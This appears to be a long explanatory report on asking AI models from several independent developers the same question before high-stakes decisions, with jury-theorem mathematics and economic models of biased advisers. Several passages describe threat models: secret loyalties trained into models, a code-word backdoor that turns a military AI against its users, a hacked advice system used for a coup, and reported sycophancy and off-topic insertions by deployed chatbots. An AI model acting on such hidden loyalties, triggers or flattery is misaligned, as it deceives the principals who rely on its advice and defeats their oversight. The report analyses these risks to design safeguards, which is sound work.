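# Consulting AI advisers from several independent developers before high-stakes decisions

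## The proposal and the reasons given for it

The proposal is to ask AI models from several independent developers the same question before making a high-stakes decision, and to compare their answers. It is a safeguard for the many people who already take advice from AI. *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?* (Frazier and Reddie, 2026) describes an AI assistant that California opened to its state employees in September 2025, and North Dakota's use of AI to summarise bills from October 2025. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (Marsh, 2026) contrasts two accounts of chatbot use by Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger. He told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots to structure his thoughts, but when the campaign group AlgorithmWatch asked for his prompts under freedom-of-information rules, the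 ministry replied that he had used no chatbots in his capacity as minister.

In this report, an adviser is an AI model, together with its instructions and tools, that someone asks for a judgment and then follows or overrules. The principal is the person or institution that asks and decides. The developer trains the model and determines how it behaves. The vendor sells access to the model and is often, but not always, the same company as the developer. For example, Redbox, an assistant for British civil servants that the consultancy Accenture helped to build, passed questions on to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. An official who checked a Redbox answer against ChatGPT could therefore have received both answers from OpenAI models.

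The principal writes one question, sends it to each adviser separately so that no answer influences another, and compares the replies. If they agree, the principal has more reason to believe them, though how much more depends on whether the advisers tend to make the same mistakes. If they disagree, a rule such as a vote or an average can combine the answers, which is called aggregation, or an adjudicator (a person or another model) can read the conflicting advice and choose. In most versions, a human makes the final decision.

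### Why advice, and why more than one adviser

Much work on AI safety aims at models that do what their principals intend. Even complete success would not improve the principals' own judgment, and a perfectly obedient AI would carry out a bad plan as efficiently as a good one. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the extreme case, in which a perfectly aligned AI helps someone stage a coup and the result is still a catastrophe. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 15*, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) had already made a similar point about "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions. An oracle can work exactly as intended and its owner can still misuse it.

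Honest mistakes are a more common problem, and some writers think AI could help prevent them by improving the principal's judgment before anyone acts. In a podcast interview published as *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI (Part 2)* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024), the researcher Carl Shulman argues that good AI advice could have changed the course of the COVID-19 pandemic at several points. AI advisers could have shown governments beforehand that prevention was worth tens of billions of dollars a year, and shown local officials in Wuhan that reporting the outbreak served the country better than playing it down. They could have urged the US president to overrule the country's disease-control agency when it blocked other laboratories' tests while its own was failing. Later, they could have made the case for spending ten times as much on early vaccine production. In these examples,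 the adviser accepts the principal's goal, even one as narrow as re-election, and corrects mistaken beliefs about how to achieve it.

Shulman was describing AI well beyond the models of 2024, and assumed that leaders would believe what it told them. *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History* extends the hope to the risks of AI itself, arguing that governments and citizens could recognise a real danger together and coordinate a response if they all had advisers that reasoned well and by shared methods. The essay assumes the advice would be good, then concedes that checking this might be too hard.

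The advice therefore has to be trustworthy, and relying on a single adviser concentrates the risk that it isn't. Its mistakes affect every decision it informs, and whoever controls it can influence all of them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes a scenario in which several outside vendors offer strategic advice systems to a country's armed forces, but most officers use the same one because it is the best. A small group of senior officers hacks into it and has it tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support in the military and is already settled. The scenario is invented, but it is ordinary market behaviour for nearly everyone to choose the best of several available advisers.

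### Five degrees of plurality

The least demanding way to ask several AIs is to run one model several times. A language model draws each next word from a probability distribution, so its answers vary from run to run. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, call this variation stochasticity and note that a run at a higher "temperature", a setting that gives unlikely words a better chance, can get past a point where another run got stuck. The principal can compare runs to see which parts of an answer were accidents of sampling, but this does not help with a mistake that the model makes every time.

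A further step is to assign different roles to copies of the same model. Singer and Garzino Demo imagine a team analysing a social crisis, with one copy instructed to reason as a neoclassical economist and another as a comparative political theorist. The first focuses on incentives and the second on power and precedent, and together they raise considerations that a neutral prompt would leave out. But both copies have the same training. If the model has a gap in its knowledge, say about a particular chemical interaction, a copy told to criticise the answer will generally have the same gap.

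Several models from one developer, perhaps a large and a small one or this year's and last year's, come from separate training runs, and some of their mistakes will differ. The same company still chose the data, wrote the rules of conduct and has a stake in the answer. (The "mixture of experts" inside many current models does not reach even this degree. Singer and Garzino Demo point out that these "experts" are components that train together towards one objective, and so share their blind spots.)

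Different developers have different owners and make their own decisions about data and behaviour, so a fault from one company's final stage of training may be confined to that company's models. *AI in Government* (prue, 2025) cites two cases from the spring of 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively agreeable after the company began training it on users' up and down votes, and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, inserted remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. Anyone who read Grok's output could see the fault, but flattery is harder to spot within a single conversation. The principal can check for it by comparing the response with one from a rival's model.

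Rival developers' models may not differ much. The leading ones, prue observes, use variants of a single architecture, the transformer, and train on overlapping data from the internet. Singer and Garzino Demo want a deeper diversity, which they call diversity of constitution, such as pairing a model trained mainly on legal texts with one trained on biology, or a transformer with a system that reasons partly by symbolic logic. By that standard, two competing general-purpose chatbots might be more alike than two specialised models from one laboratory.

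The last degree is separate control, where different people run the models, set their instructions and can alter or withdraw them. If a ministry reaches four developers' models through one vendor's platform, under one set of instructions, whoever administers the platform can bias all four answers. One way to avoid this is self-hosting, in which the ministry runs an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on its own machines, so the developer no longer handles the questions. Separate control does not guarantee separate developers, however. If two agencies each host a copy of the same open-weight model, they control their copies separately, but both copies will make the same mistakes.

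### Who has proposed what

The political scientist Alexander George made a similar argument about human advisers in 1972. He argued that a president should hear officials with opposing views debate in a managed process before choosing, which he called "multiple advocacy." George added that the debate works only if the advocates have comparable information, staff and standing, and the president leaves enough time for it.

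*Superintelligence*, by Bostrom, contains an early version of the proposal for AI. Bostrom worried that an oracle might slant its answers to serve a hidden aim, and suggested building several with slightly different code and information. A simple mechanism would compare their answers and show them to a human only if they all agreed. Bostrom expected this to help a little. The oracles would be near-copies from a single project, and the mechanism would hide their disagreements, which doesn't suit a principal who wants to know what those disagreements are about.

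K. Eric Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) gives the idea a much larger role. Drexler reprinted the relevant section in a later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which also outlines the whole arrangement. Some AI models compete to propose plans, others compete to find faults in them, and humans consider the competing critiques before choosing a plan. Drexler holds that people can get trustworthy answers from individually untrustworthy systems if the systems cannot collude, and he lists conditions that make collusion hard. The idea apparently predates its publication, since Drexler recalls that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, urged him to publish it around 1990. The scheme does not require rival companies. One organisation could build the whole panel by varying what it teaches and rewards in each member, but the panel could not then serve as a check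 on that organisation.

Forethought's coup report calls for independence between AI developers, but applies the principle to weapons. The report warns of secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions that someone trains into a model so that it serves one person or group while seeming to serve its user. Researchers have built simple demonstrations of models that hide their aims. In April 2025, Forethought judged that nobody could easily add a secret loyalty to a prominent model unnoticed, because it took too much work, but expected automated AI research to remove that obstacle. It therefore recommends that militaries use AI from several independent projects to design and develop their AI systems. An appendix, under the heading "balance of production", adds that having several weapons makers is not enough, because if they all rely on one developer's AI, that developer could subvert everything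 they build.

This rule limits damage in a way that parallel advice does not. If five developers' systems each control a fifth of a drone fleet and one is disloyal, four-fifths of the fleet still follows lawful orders. A principal who puts one question to five advisers, one of them disloyal, gets four honest answers and a dishonest one, with no indication of which is dishonest. The extra advisers protect the principal only if somebody notices the discrepancy and looks into it. The report describes the danger of relying on a single system for advice but doesn't recommend a panel. The group's later list of policy ideas covers logging, audits, whistleblower protection and rules for how government models behave, but not asking rival models the same question.

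Singer and Garzino Demo write about scientific discovery. They rely on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004), which holds that a diverse group of problem-solvers can be expected to outperform a group of the best individuals when the problem is hard enough. They also cite cases such as the search for the cause of peptic ulcers, where an influential mid-century study seemed to rule out bacteria and a few dissenters kept pursuing the correct hypothesis. Their argument applies only in part to advice, because a scientific community can pursue rival lines of inquiry for decades and see which succeeds, while a minister may have only days to choose and often never learns what the rejected option would have done.

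Few proposals deal specifically with consulting several AIs in parallel, and none presents trial results. An essay by prue suggests "ensemble governance", in which officials base critical decisions on a synthesis of outputs from several diverse models. The requirements would be strictest for national security, courts and essential infrastructure, and cities or states would run pilots first. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman suggested that American conservatives might believe Grok where they would dismiss ChatGPT, and progressives the reverse. If each model told the side that trusted it something true and unwelcome, the two sides would have reason to converge. Shulman left open whether Grok was in fact the more honest model.

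The most literal version comes from Per Kurowski, a blogger and critic of bank regulation. In *Whenever and wherever humans take important decisions* (2025), Kurowski proposed that a rotating group of citizens, assisted by a rotating group of competing chatbots, should give a second opinion on important government decisions. A longer post on the same day, *AI - ChatGPT - Grok* (2025), reproduces two chatbots' responses to the idea, including a detailed mechanism drafted by ChatGPT. Models from different providers would look for hidden assumptions and risks, but would recommend no single course and hold no authority. The government would publish every question, answer and disagreement along with its decision.

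Kurowski had, in effect, applied the procedure to the proposal itself by consulting both ChatGPT and Grok. ChatGPT's list of dangers concerned abuse of the panel, for instance by a government that controls the prompts or publishes selectively. Grok's list added practical objections: delay in a crisis, classified information, and the question of who picks the chatbots. This is one anecdote, and a second run of ChatGPT might have produced the same points. Both chatbots also responded favorably to the proposal, but chatbots tend to respond that way to ideas in general.

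### Four reasons, and the independence each one needs

Advocates give four reasons for consulting several advisers: to catch errors, to offset the developers' interests against one another, to prevent capture by one developer, and to keep advice available if a vendor drops out. They tend not to distinguish these reasons, although a panel can serve one purpose well and be useless for another.

A second adviser catches an error only if it does not make the same one. When several advisers make the same mistake on the same question, which is called a shared error, their agreement is misleading. A possible case dates from April 2025, when the Trump administration announced tariffs that included high rates on very poor countries. Observers worked out a formula that reproduced the rates, and found that several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to fix trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch concedes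 that nobody can prove the administration got the formula from a chatbot. If it did, a second chatbot would have confirmed the first one's answer. Their answers also included warnings that the formula was crude, so reading one answer carefully would have helped more than checking whether three agreed. Two models from the same developer could also catch each other's errors if they made mistakes on different questions.

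An adviser's ownership matters when its developer has a stake in the answer. Shulman gives the example of an official who asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and receives a rule that suits OpenAI. A competitor's model helps to the extent that the competitor's interests conflict with OpenAI's on that question. Their interests conflict over which company's product an agency should buy, but probably not over whether AI developers in general should face heavier liability. *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History* notes that many AI companies have a strong incentive to push subtly against concern about catastrophic risks, and a panel drawn entirely from such companies could share that bias. On those questions, an adviser from outside the industry, such as a university's model, might be more useful than a third or fourth company's.

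Capture is harder to detect than commercial interest. A commercial slant affects many answers, so a tester can measure it, but a secret loyalty may not show until it is acted on. Shulman describes a military contractor whose AI behaves normally until someone gives it a code word, after which it no longer works for the military. Neither a clean record on past questions nor a record of disagreeing with other models gives any assurance against this. The principal therefore needs to know whether any one person or company could compromise every adviser on the panel, which depends on who trained the models, who operates them and which earlier models they derive from. Forethought describes how a loyalty could spread when disloyal models help to build their successors. If one developer uses another's models to build its own, the two companies' advisers may be less independent than they appear. Unless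 the principal hosts the models itself, every extra vendor also sees the question, so a government that adds advisers to guard against hidden influence lets more outsiders know what it is deliberating about.

Advisers don't need to hold different opinions to keep advice available. If a vendor fails, suffers an outage or cuts off service, the principal needs another source, and a copy of the same model from a different vendor would fill the gap, though it would be worthless as a second opinion. As a precedent, prue cites the US Department of Defense's requirement, from the 1960s to the 1980s, that at least two separate plants be able to manufacture each critical electronic component. Because both plants made the same part, the precedent is a good argument for using several vendors to maintain continuity but a poor one for using them to catch errors. prue also points out that most advanced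 AI runs on Nvidia's processors, so a flaw in their firmware or a break in their supply could disable the services of several rival vendors on the same day.

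## How much a second opinion is worth when errors are shared

How much a second adviser adds depends on how often the two are wrong together. The mathematics here covers advisers that are honest but fallible, since advisers that mislead on purpose pose a different problem. It also covers only questions with a correct answer. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the example of whether two drugs interact. Whether a policy is fair usually has no such answer, and a vote among advisers could hide a legitimate disagreement.

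### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than one person. A group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. His theorem needs two assumptions:

- **Competence:** every member has the same probability p of being right, and p is greater than one half.
- **Independence:** learning that one member is wrong does not change the probability that another is wrong.

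Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority of an odd-numbered group is right rises as the group grows, and approaches 1. Each vote is like the toss of a coin weighted towards the truth, so as votes accumulate, the share that are correct settles close to p, which is above one half.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, calculate that if 100,000 voters are each right 51% of the time and err independently, their majority is wrong about once in eight billion decisions. They doubt the assumptions behind this result because no real electorate is that reliable, and they think the faulty assumption is that voters err independently.

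### Why advisers that never confer still err together

Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government asking economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, without letting them talk to one another. The economists' errors are still linked, because they read the same published figures and interpret them with the same theories. If those figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will get the answer wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns against confusing two kinds of independence, because votes that have no influence on one another can still be correlated if something else influences them all. Sending a question to each AI model separately keeps the models from influencing one another's answers, but it doesn't remove the correlation that comes from shared influences.

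Training data is an obvious common influence on AI models. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, study simple yes/no classifiers that learn from one shared dataset. If one case in a thousand is of some unusual kind, a dataset of a thousand cases has a 37% chance of containing no examples of it. Every classifier trained on that dataset can then be highly accurate overall and still fail on the unusual cases. Retraining on the same data doesn't add the missing examples, but with five times as much independent data, the chance of having none falls below 1%. Other errors come from random choices during training, and retraining does help with those.

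Several later theorems allow for correlated votes. According to Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that the majority vote of a very large group is still almost certain to be right if the average covariance between votes (how far they vary together) is small enough. Pivato's more general theorem requires the average covariance to shrink as the group grows. This is plausible in an electorate where most pairs of citizens have little to do with each other, but less so for a panel of AI models if they all learned from much the same text. Pivato also describes a 2004 result by Franz Dietrich and Christian List that if all the voters rely on the same few unreliable sources, adding voters cannot make the group more reliable than those sources.

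Dietrich and Spiekermann's own theorem replaces both of Condorcet's assumptions. Votes need to be independent only given the problem, which includes the evidence, the theories and anything else that affects every adviser. Competence varies with the problem, so each adviser is more likely right than wrong on easy problems and more likely wrong than right on difficult ones, where the evidence misleads. If high competence is more common than correspondingly low competence, larger groups still do better, but their reliability levels off. For example, if a group of economists faces easy problems 80% of the time and difficult ones 20%, its reliability will approach 80% as it grows but won't exceed that. *Odds Law* (2026) derives the same limit as a minimum error rate, equal to the probability that the members face a situation where they are more likely wrong than right.

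### The effective number of advisers

Many questions put to advisers ask for a number, such as the cost of a project. Suppose k advisers each give an estimate. Each adviser's error has the same variance σ², and every pair has the same error correlation r, which runs from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. The variance of their average is

σ² × (r + (1 − r)/k)

Adding advisers shrinks the second term but leaves the first alone. If the advisers were independent, an average of n of them would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of advisers, which is how many independent ones would be worth as much as the correlated panel:

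n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

However large k becomes, n never exceeds 1/r. With a correlation of 0.4, the limit is 2.5 independent advisers: two advisers are worth 1.43 independent ones, three are worth 1.67 and ten are worth 2.17. *Odds Law* points out that with a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand members are worth about ten independent ones.

Clemen and Winkler (1985) had already shown, in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and they called the upper limits on that number "remarkably low". Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine actual models and found that they were equivalent to two independent ones.

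Averaging also doesn't reduce a bias that all the advisers share. If every estimate is too low by b on average, the expected squared error of the panel's average is b² plus the variance above, and b² doesn't depend on k. The correlation doesn't reveal this bias either, because it measures only how errors move together around their average. If a hundred advisers all tend to underestimate costs by 10% and their remaining errors are unrelated, their effective number is a hundred, but their average is still about 10% too low. To detect the bias, the principal would have to compare past estimates with actual project costs, because comparing the advisers with one another wouldn't expose it.

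### Three advisers, worked through

Suppose three advisers answer a yes/no question, each is wrong 20% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are wrong 0.8% of the time (0.2³), and exactly two are wrong 9.6% of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8). The majority is therefore wrong 10.4% of the time, about half the error rate of one adviser.

Suppose instead that in 40% of cases something makes all three advisers give the same answer, which is wrong 20% of the time, and that in the other 60% they answer independently as before. Each adviser's overall error rate is still 20%, but any two advisers are now both wrong in 10.4% of cases (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.04), compared with 4% under independence. The error correlation is the difference between those two figures divided by the variance of one adviser's error, scored 1 for wrong and 0 for right, which gives (0.104 − 0.04) / (0.2 × 0.8) =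 0.4.

| | Independent | Shared in 40% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 51.2% | 62.7% |
| Two right, one wrong | 38.4% | 23.0% |
| One right, two wrong | 9.6% | 5.8% |
| All three wrong | 0.8% | 8.5% |
| Majority wrong | 10.4% | 14.2% |
| Wrong when all three agree | 1.5% | 11.9% |
| Wrong when the vote is 2–1 | 20% | 20% |

The majority vote still provides 60% of the improvement that independent advisers would have given, but unanimous answers are wrong nearly eight times as often. Independent advisers all agree on a wrong answer only if three separate mistakes coincide, whereas one shared error is enough to make all three wrong. In this example, shared errors occur in 8% of all cases, ten times as often as three separate mistakes would coincide. A principal who assumed independence would put the odds that a unanimous answer is right at 64 to 1. The true odds are a little over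 7 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 for a single adviser.

Shared error also makes agreement more common. The three advisers are unanimous 52% of the time if they are independent and 71% if they are not, so the principal sees unanimity more often, but it is weaker evidence that the advisers are right. Competent, independent advisers often disagree. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if twenty such advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers dissent on about 61% of questions. They suggest treating an unexpected shortage of dissent as a sign of dependence, after allowing for easy questions and differences in the advisers' accuracy.

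Larger panels don't make unanimous answers more reliable. With five advisers and the same sharing, a unanimous answer is wrong 13.4% of the time, but a four-to-one answer is wrong only 1.5% of the time, because the dissenting vote is evidence that the advisers answered separately. As the panel grows, the error rate of unanimous answers rises towards 20%, the rate for one adviser, because independent advisers would almost never all agree. Treating sharing as all or nothing exaggerates the effect, and in practice a lone dissenter may just be a poor model. But *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) finds something similar in a model where sharing is a matter of degree. If advisers' errors are more correlated on bad proposals than on good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality than a less lopsided vote.

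Li and Hai's model also shows that the error correlation does not determine how often a majority is wrong. In the example above, an unlimited number of advisers would bring the majority's error down to 8%, the rate of shared mistakes. In Li and Hai's model each adviser's judgment adds a common component to a private one, and the error rate of an unlimited panel is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is the correlation between the underlying judgments. For advisers that are right 80% of the time, an error correlation of 0.4 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.64, and the formula gives an error rate of nearly 15%. Both panels have the same individual accuracy and the same error correlation, but one has almost twice the minimum error of the other. The effective number is therefore a good guide to how much an average will fluctuate and only a rough guide to the reliability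 of a vote.

### A weaker adviser that errs elsewhere

When two advisers disagree on a yes/no question, there is no majority to follow, so a second opinion is useful mainly because disagreement prompts the principal to investigate. Its value depends on how often the second adviser is right when the first is wrong. In the example above, an independent second adviser would contradict 80% of the first one's mistakes, while the correlated one contradicts 48%.

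By this measure, a less accurate model can be the better second adviser. Suppose the first adviser is wrong 20% of the time, and the principal can add either a strong model or a weak one. The strong model is wrong only 15% of the time, but it is wrong on 60% of the questions the first adviser gets wrong. The weak model is wrong 30% of the time, independently of the first adviser. In a hundred questions, the first adviser makes 20 mistakes. The strong model agrees with 12 of them and so fails to catch them, while the weak model agrees with only 6.

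The weak model also raises many more false alarms. It disagrees with the first adviser on 38 of every 100 questions, and the first adviser is right on 24 of those. The strong model disagrees on 11, with 3 false alarms. Choosing the weak model means 27 more investigations to catch 6 more mistakes. If investigating settles the question, the extra work is worthwhile when the harm from an uncaught mistake outweighs the effort of four and a half investigations. A decision to go to war would easily meet that condition, but routine paperwork might not.

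The same thing happens with numerical estimates. The average of two estimates has variance (σ₁² + σ₂² + 2rσ₁σ₂)/4, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two advisers' errors (roughly their typical errors) and r is the correlation between those errors. Suppose the first adviser's typical error is 10 points. If the second adviser has a typical error of 9 points and its errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the first's, the average has a typical error of 9.0 points, which is no better than using the second adviser alone. If the second adviser instead has a typical error of 13 points but its errors are uncorrelated with the first's, the average has a typical error of 8.2 points. The uncorrelated adviser would be the better addition as long as its typical error stayed below 15 points.

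A simple average gives the less accurate adviser the same weight as the more accurate one. A principal with good records of their past errors could weight the two unequally instead. With the best weights, the less accurate adviser still gets positive weight whenever r, the correlation between their errors, is less than σ₁/σ₂, the ratio of the smaller typical error to the larger. If the typical errors are 10 and 13 points, this is true for any correlation below 0.77.

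### When a panel does worse than its best member

Condorcet's theorem assumes equally competent members, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes unequal competence as the main threat to the idea that larger groups do better. Each new member helps to cancel out other members' mistakes, but a less competent one also lowers the group's average competence. If one of three independent advisers is right 90% of the time and the other two are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 86.8% of the time, so the principal would do better to follow the best adviser alone. The two weaker advisers would each have to be right more than 75% of the time for the majority to be right more often than the best adviser.

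Correlated errors make this worse. If the two weaker advisers are the same model from two vendors, they always vote together and outvote the stronger one. If that model is right 80% of the time, so is the panel, and the 90% adviser has no effect on the result.

The majority of a panel of equally good advisers can be wrong more often than any of its members if their errors overlap in pairs. Suppose there are three advisers, each pair is wrong together on 10% of questions while the third adviser is right, and there are no other mistakes. Each adviser is wrong 20% of the time, but the majority is wrong 30% of the time. The error correlation is 0.375, slightly lower than in the worked example, where the majority did better than every member. Unanimous answers from this panel are never wrong, so the principal should trust them and ignore the majority whenever the advisers split.

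A large panel can also be less accurate than a single adviser when some questions are difficult. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe advisers that are right 99% of the time on easy problems and 49% of the time on difficult ones, with equal numbers of each. One adviser is right 74% of the time. A very large panel gets nearly every easy problem right and nearly every difficult one wrong, so it is right only about half the time. A panel of three is right 74.2% of the time, slightly better than one adviser, and the majority becomes less accurate than one adviser only when the panel has seven or more members.

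In Kohli's tests, too, the best single model roughly matched or beat the full panel. But Kohli needed the correct answers to identify that model, and a principal facing a new kind of decision may not have any. Without a panel, that principal would have to choose an adviser more or less blindly. If one adviser is right 90% of the time and two are each right 70% of the time, an adviser picked at random is right 76.7% of the time, ten percentage points less often than the majority of the three.

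## Whether advisers with opposed interests reveal the truth

If an adviser's developer profits from a particular answer, the adviser will tend to err consistently towards that answer. Adding advisers that lean the same way doesn't correct this bias, but a second adviser helps if its developer prefers that the truth be known. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, with lobbyists, lawyers and salesmen in mind, and their answers depend a good deal on how freely an adviser can lie. When their models are applied to AI, an adviser's aim can be its developer's commercial interest or a goal it acquired by accident in training.

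### Advisers that can leave facts out but not invent them

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), studied advisers who can withhold facts but cannot fabricate them, because the decision-maker can check whatever they report. Under that assumption, one adviser may be enough to reveal the truth. Suppose a vendor has put its product through ten safety tests and can either publish the results or withhold them. A sceptical buyer assumes that a vendor that withholds its results failed every test. Any vendor that passed at least one test therefore gains by publishing, so the buyer is right to assume the worst of a vendor that doesn't.

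This works only if the buyer knows that the ten tests exist and what the vendor's interest is. A principal who asks an AI model about an unfamiliar policy often doesn't know which facts are missing from the answer. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition among advisers does not generally make up for such ignorance, since two advisers with the same interest will leave out the same fact. Competition does make up for it if the advisers' interests are opposed enough that, whenever the principal is about to choose wrongly, at least one adviser prefers the choice that the full facts support. That adviser will produce the missing fact, and even a naive principal will choose well.

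Language models can invent figures and sources, so the assumption applies to them only when the principal actually checks their claims. The assumption is reasonable for a quoted statute or a calculation, but much less so for a forecast.

### Advisers that can say anything

Economists use "cheap talk" to mean statements that can't be verified and don't directly affect anyone's payoff. In the standard model, from Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982), the right answer is a number between 0 and 1, and the adviser wants the principal to choose a number that is higher by a fixed amount, called the bias. The principal corrects for the bias and the adviser allows for the correction, so precise statements lose their credibility, though rough ones can keep it. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tabulates the limits: an adviser with a bias of 0.01 can credibly distinguish seven ranges, one with a bias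 of 0.04 can distinguish four, and one with a bias of 0.12 can say only whether the answer is above or below 0.26.

In *A model of expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan added a second expert who speaks after the first. The two experts never reveal the whole truth this way. Consulting the second never helps if both lean the same way, but it always helps if they lean in opposite directions, and allowing rebuttals can then bring out the whole truth. So if two developers both want lighter regulation of AI, consulting both their models protects against slanted advice on that subject no better than consulting one, even if the companies compete for customers, though the second model might still catch an honest mistake. The result on rebuttals also suggests an addition to the basic proposal. After collecting separate answers, the principal could show each adviser the others' answers and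 ask for objections.

Marco Battaglini's *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (2002) reached a more hopeful conclusion for questions with several dimensions. Suppose a ministry must set one budget for drones and another for cyber defence. One adviser's developer sells drone software and always wants more spent on drones, but has no stake in the cyber budget. The other adviser's developer is in the reverse position. The ministry can ask each adviser about the budget in which its developer has no stake. Battaglini proved that a similar approach is nearly always possible, even with very strong biases, because each adviser agrees with the decision-maker on some combination of the dimensions. The advisers' biases must point in different directions, and the decision-maker must know those directions. Attila Ambrus and Satoru Takahashi (2008) later showed that full revelation can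 fail if the range of possible answers is limited, as it is with budgets.

### Advisers that fix their policy in advance

A third line of work, Bayesian persuasion, assumes that the adviser commits to a reporting policy before seeing the facts, and that the principal knows the policy. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a court where two-thirds of defendants are guilty and the judge wants correct verdicts. A prosecutor advising the judge alone would reveal nothing, because the judge would convict everyone anyway. A defence lawyer advising alone would report all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones as innocent. Exactly half of the defendants reported as innocent would then be innocent, which is just enough for this judge to acquit them all.

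If each lawyer adopts that policy without knowing about the other, and the judge listens to both, the judge reaches the right verdict two-thirds of the time, no more often than by convicting everyone without a hearing. If the lawyers know about each other and plan accordingly, the judge learns the whole truth.

A principal who quietly compares four chatbots may be closer to the first court than the second. A developer that expects people to consult only its own model has no reason to anticipate a rival's answer, so the two developers' interests can be opposed without producing any of the effect the theory describes.

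According to *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026), Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica (2017) identified conditions under which competing advisers reveal at least as much as colluding ones would. The main condition is that any adviser can, on its own, add whatever the others have left out. Rivals cannot withdraw a fact once it is disclosed, so an adviser that would gain from more disclosure can disclose more. This mechanism fails if only one adviser has access to a fact. Matching what colluding advisers would reveal is also a low standard, because they might reveal nothing.

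Dilip Ravindran and Zhihan Cui, in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020), found that advisers whose interests are exactly opposed must reveal everything, under a technical condition. Collina and colleagues point out that this condition requires the decision-maker to have a different best action for every possible state of the world. A minister's yes-or-no decision doesn't meet it, because many states call for the same answer.

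### Competition among misaligned AI models

Collina and colleagues apply this theory to AI and allow a conversation instead of a single message. Each developer fixes a "conversation rule", which represents a trained and deployed model. The user learns how each model behaves, questions each one separately, updates her beliefs and acts. Each developer's payoff depends on her action and the state of the world, and a developer gets nothing merely for having her as a customer.

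Their central assumption, "approximate market alignment", concerns the developers as a group. Write u(a, y) for the user's utility from action a in state y, and Uᵢ(a, y) for the utility of developer i, one of k. There must be weights w₁, …, w_k, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every state

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

All such weighted averages together form the convex hull of the developers' utilities, so the condition is that the user's utility lies within ε of that hull, up to an additive constant. No single developer needs to share the user's goals. The weights must exist, but the user doesn't need to know them.

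A medical example shows what the condition requires. A patient can choose treatment A, worth 6 to them, treatment B, worth 5, or no treatment, worth 7. Each treatment's developer also runs an adviser, which values the patient's outcome as the patient does but gains another 3 if the patient chooses its developer's treatment.

| | A | B | No treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the patient | 6 | 5 | 7 |
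| Value to A's developer | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Value to B's developer | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Average of the two developers | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7 |

If the only choice is between A and B, the rival interests cancel. The average puts A one point above B, just as the patient does, and the constant c absorbs the extra 1.5 points on each. If the patient can also refuse treatment, the average wrongly puts A first, ahead of no treatment. No other weighting gives the right order, because ranking no treatment above A requires giving B's developer more than twice the weight of A's, while ranking A above B requires giving it less than twice. Neither developer gains if the patient refuses treatment, so any weighting favours selling a treatment.

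Collina and colleagues give a similar example, in which drug companies sponsor the models that doctors consult. They argue that the companies' biases cancel if every relevant manufacturer takes part, because each drug has one manufacturer. This holds only if the doctor always prescribes something. Adding more drug companies would not help, but adding an insurer's adviser might. If the insurer values the patient's outcome and gains 3 when the patient takes nothing, the average of the three advisers' values is 7 for A, 6 for B and 8 for no treatment, which matches the patient's ranking. The useful adviser to add is therefore one whose developer gains from an option that benefits no other developer on the panel. The example does not show whether real AI developers share interests on a given question.

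### What the theorems guarantee

Suppose one perfectly aligned adviser could lead the user to her best action. Collina and colleagues prove that, under the market condition, she does almost as well with the misaligned advisers, getting an expected utility within 2ε of what the aligned one would give her. This holds in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every set of policies in which no developer could gain by changing only its own policy.

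If the user were doing worse than this, her utility would rise by more than 2ε if one developer switched to the policy that a perfectly aligned adviser would use. Her utility is close to a weighted average of the developers' utilities, so the weighted average of their gains from such a switch would also be positive. At least one developer would therefore gain by switching, which means the starting point was not an equilibrium.

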